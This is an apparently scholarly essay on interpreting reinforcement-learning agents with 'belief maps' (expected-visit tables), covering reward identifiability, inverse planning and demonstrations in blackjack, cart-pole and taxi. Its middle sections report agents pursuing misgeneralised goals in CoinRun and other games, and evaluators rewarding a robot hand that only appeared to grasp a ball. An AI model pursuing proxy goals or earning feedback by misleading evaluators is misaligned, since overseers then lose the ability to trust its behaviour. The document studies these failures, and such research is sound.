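Each row of **P** with subscript π gives the probabilities of the next state if the agent follows its policy, and **P** with subscript *a* gives them if it takes action *a* instead. The inverse matrix in the middle equals **I** + γ**P** + γ²**P**² and so on, with one term for each step into the future, so it is a table of expected visits. Carvalho and colleagues use the same inverse to calculate the successor representation. Multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the value of each state. The first bracket compares the policy's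 next states with those that *a* would lead to, and the policy's must be worth at least as much.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition. So does a constant reward in the two-room building, where every run lasts three steps and a reward of 1 per step gives a discounted total of 2.71 whichever way the agent goes. Ng and Russell considered having so many solutions a key issue and suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. This is a sensible way to get a single answer, but the chosen reward may not be the one the agent was trained on.

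One can even build compatible rewards to order. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the recipe for tasks of fixed length, and the discounted version is

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right]-A(s,a).$$

*V* can be any number for each state. The penalty *A* can be any number from zero up for each action that the policy avoids, and is zero for the actions it takes. (*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prints a plus sign before the expected next value, where the derivation needs a minus.) The two-room building has five states and one avoided action, so there are six numbers to choose, as many as there are rewards to explain. Setting *V* to 2 for G1, 1.8 for corridor L and 1.62 for the hall gives the training reward. Changing only G1's *V* to 0 gives the reward that is positive only in the corridor, and changing it to 4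 gives the one in which the corridor has a reward of −1.8.

### Reward shaping

Engineers sometimes alter a reward on purpose, to give an agent hints along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign every state a number Φ, its *potential*, with zero for the end of the run. Then, for each move from *s* to *s′*, add

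$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The first step of a run adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), whose second term cancels the first term of the step before. This continues until only −Φ(*s*₀) remains at the end of the run. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If G1 has a potential of 2 and everything else has 0, the reward for entering G1 from the corridor rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the reward for acting in G1 falls by 2. This turns the training reward into the reward given only in the corridor.

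Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may alter the optimal policy unless we assume more about the environment. In a known environment, many other changes are harmless. For example, if the agent already goes left, a penalty of 5 for going right does not change its route.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued what different kinds of evidence leave open, assuming unlimited data and an observer who knows the environment. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, their results come to this:

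| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | The value of each state, and the size of the penalty for each inferior action |
| Runs of an agent that sometimes takes every optimal action | The same, and also which actions are best in states the agent never visits |
| Action frequencies of an agent that takes better actions more often, by a known formula | Shaping |
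| All Q-values of a known policy | Nothing |

An imperfect agent thus reveals more than a perfect one. If it takes the second-best action 40% of the time, that action is probably nearly as good as the best. A perfect agent would never take it, however small the difference. The results for optimal agents also assume that any action the agent never takes is worse. An agent that always breaks ties the same way violates this assumption. It never goes right in the hall, even though going right is just as good, so an observer who doesn't know how it breaks ties would wrongly rule out the training reward.

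### Solving for the reward

The last row of the table suggests that a viewer with enough numbers could recover the reward exactly. Suppose there are *n* state–action pairs and the viewer has the exact map and Q-value for each. Let **M** be the square matrix whose rows are the maps, and let **q** and **r** be the columns of Q-values and rewards. Each Q-value is the sum of the rewards weighted by expected visits, so **q** = **Mr**. This gives *n* equations in the *n* unknown rewards.

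The equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Let **P** now contain the probability of moving from each pair to each next pair under the policy. In these symbols, the recursive rule for expected visits is **M** = **I** + γ**PM**. Rearranging gives (**I** − γ**P**)**M** = **I**, which means that **M** has the inverse **I** − γ**P**. Applying this inverse to **q** gives

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\mid s,a\right],$$

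where *a′* is the policy's next action. This is the Bellman equation, the recursive rule for Q-values, solved for the reward.

In the two-room building, we can do this by hand, starting from the end. The map for acting in G1 has a single visit and the Q-value is 2, so the reward there is 2. Corridor L has a Q-value of 1.8, and G1 accounts for all of it (0.9 × 2 = 1.8), so the corridor gives no reward. The same subtraction shows that going left in the hall gives no reward either. If the only reward were 1.8 in the corridor, the maps and the Q-values in the hall and corridor would be identical, but the Q-value in G1 would be 0. A viewer who looks only at the hall therefore can't tell the two rewards apart.

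The maps alone can't identify the reward, because they fit every reward that makes the policy optimal, including zero. The Q-values alone are enough for Skalse and colleagues only because their observer already knows the environment and the policy. The maps can replace that knowledge, since a viewer who inverts **M** and knows γ can work out where each action leads. The maps therefore distinguish the two buildings in the crossed corridors example, which had the same Q-values and could otherwise be told apart only by a floor plan.

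For belief maps, the calculation can work long before training ends, because consistency holds after every update. After two passes through the left branch, the map for acting in G1 had 0.75 visits to G1 and the Q-value was 1.5, so the reward is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2. The corridor's map had 0.75 visits to the corridor itself and 0.225 to G1, and its Q-value was 0.45. The visits to G1 account for all of that value (0.225 × 2 = 0.45), so the corridor's reward is zero. The maps and Q-values were still badly wrong, but their errors matched. The method fails for a state-action pair that the agent has never tried, because its map is empty.

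However, this calculation recovers only the training reward. That would be useful to an auditor who has the agent's tables but not its reward function. But the designers already know the reward, and the calculation couldn't show them that the agent had learned to pursue something else.

Small errors in the Q-values can also cause large errors in the calculated reward. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, its Q-values should all be 100. If each is off by up to 1%, the subtraction can produce an error of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, nearly twice the true reward.

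Another ambiguity arises if the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose that going left in the slippery hall takes the agent to corridor L four times in five and to corridor R otherwise. A bonus of 1 only for reaching L averages 0.8, and so does a bonus of 4 only for reaching R, so both rewards give the same maps and Q-values. If the floor dries and going left always leads to L, the first bonus averages 1 and the second 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for every action whose outcome probabilities change, a reward that fits the old Q-values can have any average in the new environment.

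### One picture instead of the whole set

A person looking at a display gets far less information than the full map contains. In a task with 3,000 state–action pairs, one picture shows 3,000 of the map's nine million entries. It gives at most one equation for the 3,000 unknown rewards, and only if its Q-value is also shown. Displays also often use shading instead of numbers, and few people could tell 0.81 from 0.9 by eye.

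Showing the map of a rejected action tells the viewer somewhat more about the objective. A contrastive map is the map of the chosen action minus the map of the rejected one. For going left in the hall, its values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 on the left and -1, -0.9 and -0.81 on the right. If the agent prefers left, the sum of these values, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, must be positive. This condition rules out only half of all reward tables.

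Outside knowledge can help much more. Suppose the viewer knows that exactly one action in the building gives a reward, and that the reward is 2. A Q-value of 1.62 then requires 1.62 / 2 = 0.81 visits. The only entry of that size on the left is G1, so the viewer can identify the goal from a single picture. If the viewer didn't know the reward was 2, the hall, the corridor and the room would all still be possible.

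Frequent visits do not necessarily mean high reward, though some algorithms lean towards treating them that way. Kim and colleagues warn that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable, tends to favour state-action pairs that the agent visits often, whether or not visiting them is optimal. Their own approach collects behaviour from several imperfect agents, but it needs someone to supply a limit on how far each agent falls short of the optimum. Each agent's behaviour can then rule out rewards but cannot restore one already ruled out.

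Changing the agent's circumstances also helps identify its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random, so that their action frequencies reveal how strongly they prefer one action to another. They found that observing such an agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward up to an added constant. In the two-room building, if γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the training reward still leaves left and right tied, at 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 each. But if the left side instead gives a reward of 1.8 in the corridor and nothing in the room, going left is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, which breaks the tie.

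### Objectives that agree throughout training

So far the agent has pursued the training reward, and the difficulty has been working out what that reward was. Real agents can also pursue a different goal, as the invented agent did when it headed for lamps instead of rooms. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the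 wrong goal.

In training, a belief map could not have distinguished an agent whose objective is the coin from one whose objective is to reach the right-hand end, because both take the same route and stop in the same place. If the route takes 50 steps and γ is 0.99, touching the coin and reaching the end both have about 0.61 expected visits. Giving the two events separate entries would not help, since the entries would always be equal. Even a perfectly accurate map that matched every Q-value would fit both objectives.

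Objectives that produce the same visits can be told apart only by changing the level, and one change may not be enough. Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't after the coin, but it might have been after the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Following earlier work by Amin and Singh, they distinguish objectives that differ only in form, such as two rewards of which one is double the other, from objectives that would lead to different behaviour in some situation the agent hasn't met. An observer can safely ignore differences in form, but the other kind is dangerous, and more maps from the same levels won't reveal it.

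The wall experiment also raises a problem for any display that explains value estimates. This agent has two parts, a policy that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates value. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy still moved the agent through the wall. A map learned alongside the critic would explain the critic's estimates, which here were a poor guide to where the agent was going. The problem is less acute for the agents Yau and colleagues studied, because they choose actions by their Q-values.

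In another of the games, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A map from training would show many expected visits to keys because the agent needs them to open chests, so the map couldn't show whether keys had become a goal in themselves. The same ambiguity arose with the corridor and the room, but here the two possible goals lead to different behavior in the test levels.

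More varied training makes the problem rarer. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. So an agent can keep pursuing the wrong objective even when its training contains evidence against it.

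*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin after further training in levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward information there. The rewards it had seen fitted both objectives equally well, so the preference for the coin must have come from the design of the learning algorithm.

An engineer could also ask for the agent's belief map in a changed level. If the maps are stored in a table, the changed level consists of new states, and their maps are empty. A network always produces a map, extrapolating from the levels it was trained on. That map might show the agent running past the coin, which would be a useful warning, but it could be wrong because the level is unfamiliar. Running the agent in the changed level would show whether it does run past the coin. Both methods require the engineer to think of moving the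 coin first.

### Inverse planning and prior expectations

People name goals all the time on evidence that is logically insufficient. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that they do it by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer assumes that the agent acts more or less rationally, asks how likely its actions would be under each possible goal, and weighs the answers by how plausible each goal was to begin with. For a viewer looking at a belief map, the rule would be

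$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{map})\;\propto\;P(\text{map}\mid\text{goal})\times P(\text{goal}).$$

In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged what the figures were heading for. Models of this kind predicted the judgements well, though which starting assumptions fitted best depended on the situation. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) had earlier applied the same reasoning to inverse reinforcement learning, so that an algorithm returns a probability for each possible reward instead of a single reward.

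When the goals under consideration predict the same map, the viewer's conclusion depends entirely on the last factor in the rule, the *prior*. Suppose a viewer of the CoinRun agent starts out 95% sure that a game character near a coin wants the coin, and gives a 5% chance that it wants to reach the right-hand end. A training map is equally likely under both goals, so the viewer remains 95% sure of the wrong answer despite reasoning correctly. A detailed, accurate map may also make the viewer feel that the evidence supports their guess, even though it hasn't changed the odds.

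It isn't obvious what a neutral prior would be. Treating every table of rewards within some range as equally likely favours some policies over others, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. For example, a hall might have three doors, one leading to G1 and two leading to G2 by separate corridors. If rewards are drawn at random, the door to G1 is the best choice more than a third of the time, because the other two routes share the reward in G2 and tend to be good or bad together. Langosco and colleagues use a similar formula to define the objective that a misgeneralising agent appears to pursue, and they concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

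A belief map lets a viewer tell a mistaken expectation from a strange goal, which watching the agent alone doesn't. When the door to corridor L is locked, an observer who assumes that the agent knows its surroundings might decide that it wants to be in the hall. The map shows that the agent still expects to visit the corridor and G1, though it doesn't show which of the expected places matters.

### An evaluator's beliefs as visit counts

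Expected visits can also describe what a person believes about an agent. People who rate an AI system's behaviour may be wrong about what it did. In an earlier experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose crediting such feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed had happened.

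In their model, the evaluator sees an observation *o*, such as a video, and forms a belief about how strongly each of several features ω is present. The feedback is the sum of these beliefs, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values the feature:

$$G(o)=\sum_{\omega}\varepsilon(o,\omega)\,R(\omega).$$

In one version of the model, the features are transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The belief ε is then the expected discounted number of times each transition occurred, given what the evaluator saw. It has nearly the same form as a belief map, but it represents the evaluator's expectations about the agent, and *R* represents the evaluator's values. Designers who infer *R* learn what the evaluator wants from the agent, but not what the agent is pursuing.

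Lang and Forré ask when the feedback determines how the evaluator would rate every possible behaviour. In one example, a child, Alice, rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four independent equations, which can be solved to find the value she places on each feature: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Three ratings would not be enough without some prior knowledge, for instance that a child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons to the same degree.

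In another example, an evaluator rates computer code and misses a security flaw. If no sample makes them think of a flaw, their ratings fit every attitude to flaws, including approval. Adding one sample in which they do notice a flaw solves the problem, even though they still misjudge the other sample. But the calculation requires knowing what the evaluator believed each time, including where they were mistaken. Lang and Forré regard such exact knowledge as unrealistic. They show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can, but this may leave more ambiguity.

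A person who sees several of an agent's belief maps together with their Q-values can use the same algebra. Each map adds an equation, and the possible rewards are those that satisfy every equation. The two-room building has six unknown rewards, so determining them takes six independent maps. If the person can safely assume that the hall and the corridors give no reward, the maps for going left and going right are enough.

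## What belief maps showed in blackjack, cart-pole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three small tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of practice environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, they trained agents, drew the agents' maps and described what they saw. The researchers already knew the rules and roughly how a good agent plays, so the demonstrations show what experts can read from a map when they know what to expect.

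### Blackjack

In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over (going bust). Yau and colleagues used a simplified version with an infinite deck, so the odds of drawing each card never change, and the player can only hit (take a card) or stick (stop). The agent played 500,000 games with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. The published maps start from a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7.

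Both maps have a strong mark at the current hand because every continuation starts there. The map for hitting also spreads over higher totals, with a second peak at 20. Yau and colleagues conclude that the agent intends to keep hitting until its total is high enough. They say lower totals are fainter because there are fewer ways to reach them, and they expect the peak at 20 because face cards count as 10.

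One can check this reading by calculating the exact expected visits for two players. The first hits on everything up to 16, which is standard play against a 7. The second is more cautious and sticks on 12 or more.

| After hitting on 10 | Player that hits up to 16 | Player that sticks from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to 12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Visits to 17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Visits to 20 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
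| Going bust | 0.21 | 0 |

Both players have the peak at 20 because four of the thirteen card ranks take a hand straight from 10 to 20, so the peak mostly reflects the deck rather than the player's strategy. The gradual rise from 12 to 17 reflects the strategy, but it would be hard to see in a learned map. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a map is about as noisy as an average over the last 19 hits from that hand, however long training lasts. The typical error in the entry for 17 is about 0.06, twice the difference between the two players.

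The chance of going bust separates the players much better. Yau and colleagues drew it in a second, small map, which shows how the agent expects the hand to end. That map is probably more useful to a reader who wants to know how much risk the agent takes.

### Cart-pole

In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep the pole standing on it from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. Yau and colleagues divided these four measurements into 3, 3, 6 and 3 ranges, which gives 162 possible states. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

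Yau and colleagues compared the cart-pole belief map with a forward simulation, a kind of explanation van der Waa and colleagues proposed in 2018. The map was more diffuse than the simulated run. Yau and colleagues believe this is because cart-pole is chaotic but deterministic. A simulation that starts from exactly the same position always goes the same way, but the agent observes only which of the 162 states it is in. Tiny differences within that state lead to different futures, and the map averages over those futures.

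This explanation is plausible, but it makes the comparison slightly unfair to simulation, because a single run can't show a spread. If an engineer started many runs from different positions within the same state, the simulated picture would blur too, and only the remaining difference would be specific to the agent's beliefs.

The map learned by a neural network was fuzzier still. When a reviewer asked what this meant, Yau and colleagues suggested that the map network's learning signal might be too weak, since most entries in each update are zero, or that the agent's stored experience might contain poor runs that had shifted its behaviour. They called this another example of the insights their method provides, but they ran no test to tell the two causes apart. If the weak signal was the cause, the fuzziness was a fault in the map rather than a fact about the agent.

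*Supplementary Materials for ‘What Did You Think Would Happen?’* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) reports that multiplying the tabular cart-pole maps by the rewards recovered the Q-values exactly, apart from rounding. This check is especially weak in cart-pole because every step gives a reward of 1, so the Q-value is the sum of the map's entries, whichever states they belong to.

### Taxi

The taxi agent drives around a grid of 25 squares with some walls. It has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked places and take them to another. There are 500 states, one for each combination of the taxi's square, the passenger's position (which may be in the taxi) and the destination. The agent gets a reward of 20 for delivering the passenger and a reward of −1 for every ordinary step.

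Yau and colleagues drew the agent's map at several points along a trip, using yellow for squares it expected to cross without the passenger and green for those it expected to cross with the passenger. Early maps show several possible routes on top of one another, including the outward and return journeys. As the trip goes on, only a single shortest path remains, and Yau and colleagues say that the agent's intentions "become clearer over time".

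The alternative routes are more likely a mixture of past tie-breaks, like the split between the two rooms in the porch's map, than a sign that the agent is still deciding. A trained agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has a fixed route from each state, and nothing in the taxi's world is random once the trip has begun. There are fewer alternatives to mix closer to the destination.

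Discounting also makes the later maps look sharper. The main paper gives a discount factor of 1 for the tabular taxi agent and the supplement gives 0.9, but the published Q-values settle the matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trip that ends on the *n*th step is worth

$$30\times 0.9^{\,n-1}-10.$$

This gives 11.87 for four steps and 7.7147 for six, and both appear in the paper. Without discounting, the exact values would all be whole numbers, so the supplement is right. A visit to the destination therefore counts for only 0.25 when the trip has 14 steps left, compared with 0.73 when it has four. Some of the growing clarity comes from this weighting.

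### Comparing two actions

To show why an agent prefers one action, Yau and colleagues compared that action's map with the map of the second-best action. Each taxi comparison has five panels. Two show the original maps, two show the visits the agent expects more of after each action than after the other, and the last shows the visits that both maps share.

The table below compares the published Q-values with exact ones. For the tabular agent, the exact values come from the formula above. The neural-network agent used no discounting, so a trip of *n* steps is worth 21 − *n*.

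| Comparison | Best action, agent's value | Exact value | Second-best, agent's value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular agent, two equal routes | 7.7147 | 7.7147 (6 steps) | 7.0777 | 7.7147 (6 steps) |
| Tabular agent, detour | 11.87 | 11.87 (4 steps) | 7.6599 | 7.7147 (6 steps) |
| Tabular agent, car stays put | −2.3744 | −2.3744 (14 steps) | −5.204 | −3.137 (15 steps) |
| Network agent, two equal routes | 14.9908 | 15 (6 steps) | 14.9858 | 15 (6 steps) |
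| Network agent, detour | 17.9323 | 18 (3 steps) | 15.9981 | 16 (5 steps) |

In the first comparison, the agent can go east or south, and the maps show two separate routes. Yau and colleagues present this as a real case of value ambiguity, in which Q-values alone don't reveal the route. The routes are equally good, but the tabular agent values the southern one 0.64 lower, most likely because it tried going south less often and hadn't finished learning that action's value. The network agent's two values differ by only 0.005, so it is the better example of a tie.

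A contrastive map, made by subtracting one action's belief map from another's, shows what would happen differently, but the viewer still has to work out which differences matter. Yau and colleagues say the subtraction reveals which future states make the best action better, but this can't be true of a tie, where neither action is better. In the tied case, the difference panels highlight both routes, even though the rewards along them cancel out.

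In the second comparison, the worse action takes the car one square away, and it then has to come back. A reviewer asked why one of the difference panels was not blank, since both maps covered the same squares. Yau and colleagues explained that the detour delays the rest of the route, and discounting makes later visits count for less. Two steps' delay reduces each of those visits to 0.81 of its former size. The reviewer, who knew the field and had the paper to hand, had looked at the panel and not seen why it was shaded. (A misprint in the caption, which gave two columns the same description, can't have helped.)

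In the third comparison, which Yau and colleagues call a failure case, the worse action leaves the car stuck in the same state. Driving into a wall once and then taking the best route is worth −3.137, while staying there forever is worth −10. The agent instead estimated −5.204, about what it would have calculated if it last tried the move when it still valued that square at −4.7. The agent seems to have learned that the move was bad and stopped trying it, so its estimate and the accompanying map stayed out of date. A belief map is useful here, though it helps to have the numbers too.

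Yau and colleagues also scaled the maps between 0 and 1 before comparing them. If they scaled each map by its own largest entry, the differences between maps would no longer match the difference in Q-values. In the detour, the current square has 1.81 visits because the car returns to it, and scaling that to 1 would reduce the values along the rest of the route by almost half.

The supplement contains contrastive maps for the other two tasks. With a hand of 17 against a dealer's 9, the blackjack agent prefers to stick, and the map shows that it would probably lose if it hit. This matches the odds, since nine of the thirteen card ranks would take the hand over 21.

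The cart-pole maps are more troubling. Yau and colleagues compared moving left and right in state 79 for two agents. The agent trained by Monte Carlo moves right, which according to the caption offers greater stability, while moving left risks heading for the edges. The agent trained by Q-learning moves left, which according to its caption is the safer way to stay in the middle, while moving right could lead to failure. Both captions may be correct, because the agents have different policies and either push may be safe if the agent follows it up properly. But when the explanations for opposite choices sound equally sensible, a reader has no way to notice a bad one. Checking whether each agent's expectations were sound would require counting how often it dropped the pole after each push.

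### Belief maps and forward simulation

The cart-pole comparison doesn't settle what a belief map adds to forward simulation, because the difference probably came from the coarse division into states.

When a NeurIPS reviewer raised this question, Yau and colleagues replied with the example of the blackjack agent trained on a small, biased store of experience. Its belief map shows that it expects to reach 20 every time it hits on 15. In the real game, it reaches 20 only if it draws a five, which has a chance of about 8%, and it goes bust about 54% of the time. Forward simulation shows these real outcomes, so they argued that it gives no insight into what went wrong in training.

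Even without the belief map, an engineer who compared the agent's Q-value for hitting on 15 with its average winnings in simulation would see that the agent was far too optimistic. The map also shows the particular false belief behind the optimism, so the engineer knows where to look in the training data.

The reviewer still doubted whether such cases matter outside engineered examples. Small samples can produce them by chance, which supports Yau and colleagues. If a fixed batch contains only one hit on 15, the agent will come to treat whatever card followed as certain, even though nobody chose that card. In a large task, many states will have only a few recorded visits, so false certainties of this kind should be common. One blackjack hand can't show how often they change what an agent does, or how often an engineer would find them in a map.

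The reviewer had also suggested simulating the agent in a model built from its stored experience, but the reply did not address this. In such a model, every hit on 15 would lead to 20, just as in the belief map. The map's only advantage over that kind of simulation in this example is that the engineer doesn't need to have kept the data or to build the model.

### What the reviewers asked for

Another reviewer found the maps interesting but didn't know how to confirm or refute Yau and colleagues' interpretations of them, and proposed two tests. The first was to use information from a map to change the agent's behaviour. In the taxi task, an engineer could block a square marked on the map as part of the route, then one left blank, and see whether the taxi changed course only when the marked square was blocked. The second was to build an agent whose intent is known beforehand and check whether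 it appears in the map.

The badly trained blackjack agent partly meets the second test. Yau and colleagues had trained it in a way that misrepresented the game, and its map showed a matching false expectation. They offered the map as evidence of the agent's intent, along with the proof of consistency and their numerical checks of it. However, they knew about the biased training before they looked at the map. A stricter test would have given unlabelled maps to someone who didn't know which agent had the biased training. Yau and colleagues also did not report an intervention.

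The proofs concern only consistency, so they can't replace such tests. Yau and colleagues warn in their broader impact statement that a failure of their system could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and they say their proofs rule this out for tabular Q-learning. But people can still misread a consistent map, as they would if they took the peak at 20 for a sign of careful play.

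In a small accidental test during peer review, one reviewer correctly trusted the maps over the text. The submitted paper described a bias in the neural-network taxi agent, but the reviewer couldn't find it in the maps. Yau and colleagues confirmed that it wasn't there and said the sentence describing it came from an earlier draft with different results.

Another reviewer wanted evidence that the maps help their intended audience, and a comparison with *reward decomposition*, a method that splits the Q-value by type of reward. Yau and colleagues answered that their audience is practitioners trying to understand their own agents. They declined to run a comparative user study because they saw the two methods as complementary. They thought a study on any one task would show only which kind of information was more relevant to that task.

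This is a fair reason not to compare the methods with each other, though knowing which display suits which task would help practitioners. But it doesn't justify leaving the maps themselves untested. A study could give half of its participants a belief map and the other half only the Q-values, then ask both groups where the taxi will go or what is wrong with the blackjack agent.

### Later work

Lambertini and Landini, students on a 2020/21 reinforcement learning course, reimplemented belief maps. Their project, *RL FinalProject*, includes maps for cart-pole and taxi and experiments aimed at larger environments. Published research has tended to change the display rather than reimplement it. Ruggeri and colleagues, for example, predict outcomes separately for each future time step. In the taxi task, such a display could separate the outward and return journeys, which a belief map overlays.

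Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, criticise both sides of the earlier dispute. They argue that a simulation that follows only the most probable path can miss an unlikely disaster, and that a table of every possible future may be too hard to learn in a complex problem. In their method, the user sorts possible events into a few groups, and a separate critic for each group learns to estimate the value of an action when an event from that group follows. For a blackjack player who hits on 15, one critic could cover the cards that bust the hand and another the cards that don't. The average of the critics' estimates, weighted by how often each group occurs, should roughly equal the agent's Q-value.

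Tsuchiya and colleagues tested this on a simulated power network, where an agent places resources such as power-supply vehicles in three areas before an accident. They report that fairly few critics were enough to show the trade-offs behind the agent's choices. The user gets a short answer in familiar terms but has to know in advance which events to ask about. This method might also fail on the agent that expected a 20 after every 15. If that agent's stored experience contained no busts on 15, the critic for busts would have had none to learn from for that hand.

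In a 2025 doctoral thesis that surveys the field, Towers says belief maps accurately predict which states an agent will visit in all three tasks. The demonstrations do not fully support this, because the cart-pole maps are diffuse. Accurate prediction was also not quite the aim, since the biased blackjack agent's map is informative because its predictions are wrong. Towers also notes that Yau and colleagues did not survey users.

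Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best on problems small enough for a table. For larger ones, they suggest keeping entries for concepts that people recognise rather than for every state. In chess, the map might then show that a move is likely to lead to a pinned knight, without listing the positions where that could happen. They told the reviewers that combining concepts with belief maps would take significant further work.

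## Simulation tests of displays for larger problems

The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, so its agent stores 3,000 Q-values. A full set of belief maps has nine million entries. At four bytes per number, the Q-values take up 12 kilobytes and the maps 36 megabytes. Each training step changes one Q-value and up to 3,000 map entries.

Many of these entries are always zero. According to the *Taxi* page of Gymnasium, the library that succeeded OpenAI Gym, only 404 of the 500 states can occur, because the trip normally ends when the passenger reaches the destination. The destination also stays the same throughout a trip, so a map needs no entries for the other three destinations. A program that used both facts would need only about 1.4 million entries. But doubling the sides of the grid would quadruple the number of squares and make the maps 16 times as large.

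A neural network avoids storing the table, but it still needs one output for every entry in a map. Yau and colleagues reduced the outputs of their neural-network taxi agent's map from 3,000 to 500 by counting visits to each state regardless of the action taken. The layer sizes in their supplement imply that the map network still has about 3.9 million weights, compared with 1.0 million for the network that estimates the Q-values. Leaving out the actions also makes the map harder to check. At the destination with the passenger aboard, dropping the passenger off gives a reward of 20 and driving on gives −1, so there is no single reward by which to multiply the visits to that state.

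When the agent works from images, there are too many possible states to list. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹²⁰. A display for such a task has to show something coarser than states, such as a few groups of states, a few kinds of event, or only the rewards. Among published methods for showing expected outcomes, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 that show future states and ten that show future rewards.

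### Grouping states

Yau and colleagues suggested but did not test replacing states with human concepts. They would use *concept activation vectors*, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that researchers find by giving it examples of a concept. With ten concepts, the taxi's 3,000 maps would have 30,000 entries in total. An entry for a concept such as "passenger aboard" would show the taxi's expected time carrying the passenger but not its route. The entries would add up to the Q-value only if the concepts determined the reward.

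Successor features shrink the maps in the same way. However, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes one method in which the network learns the features by using them to predict the reward and reconstruct the state. This training does not require the features to be meaningful to a person.

Tsuchiya and colleagues have the user choose the groups. In their power-network task, an accident damages one of three areas or all three, and the damage can take 125,240 combinations of values. They replaced these with four types of accident and trained one critic for each. Each supply vehicle the agent has placed in an area can cover 10 megawatts of damage there. For an accident in one area, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the vehicles there can cover the damage, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the shortfall. For an accident in all three areas, it receives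 0.35 for each area covered, with a smaller penalty for each megawatt of shortfall.

The table below shows the average reward from the first accident, calculated from these rules, for the agent's preferred allocation and two alternatives that Tsuchiya and colleagues compared with it.

| Accident | Chance | 15, 15 and 15 vehicles (agent's choice) | 20, 15 and 10 vehicles | 20, 10 and 15 vehicles |
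|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 only | 20% | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Area 2 only | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Area 3 only | 10% | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| All three areas | 40% | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **Average** | | **0.90** | **0.80** | **0.74** |

The critics, which also account for later steps, showed the same trade-off. The agent's choice is weak against severe damage in area 1, and each alternative protects area 1 but leaves another area less protected. A user can see this trade-off from four numbers, which would be impossible with 125,240.

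Each critic learns only from the steps on which its own type of accident happened. If it also used its own estimates for the steps after that, its values would be right only if the same type of accident happened every time. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore take the value of the next state from the original agent, whose estimates reflect the usual mixture of accidents.

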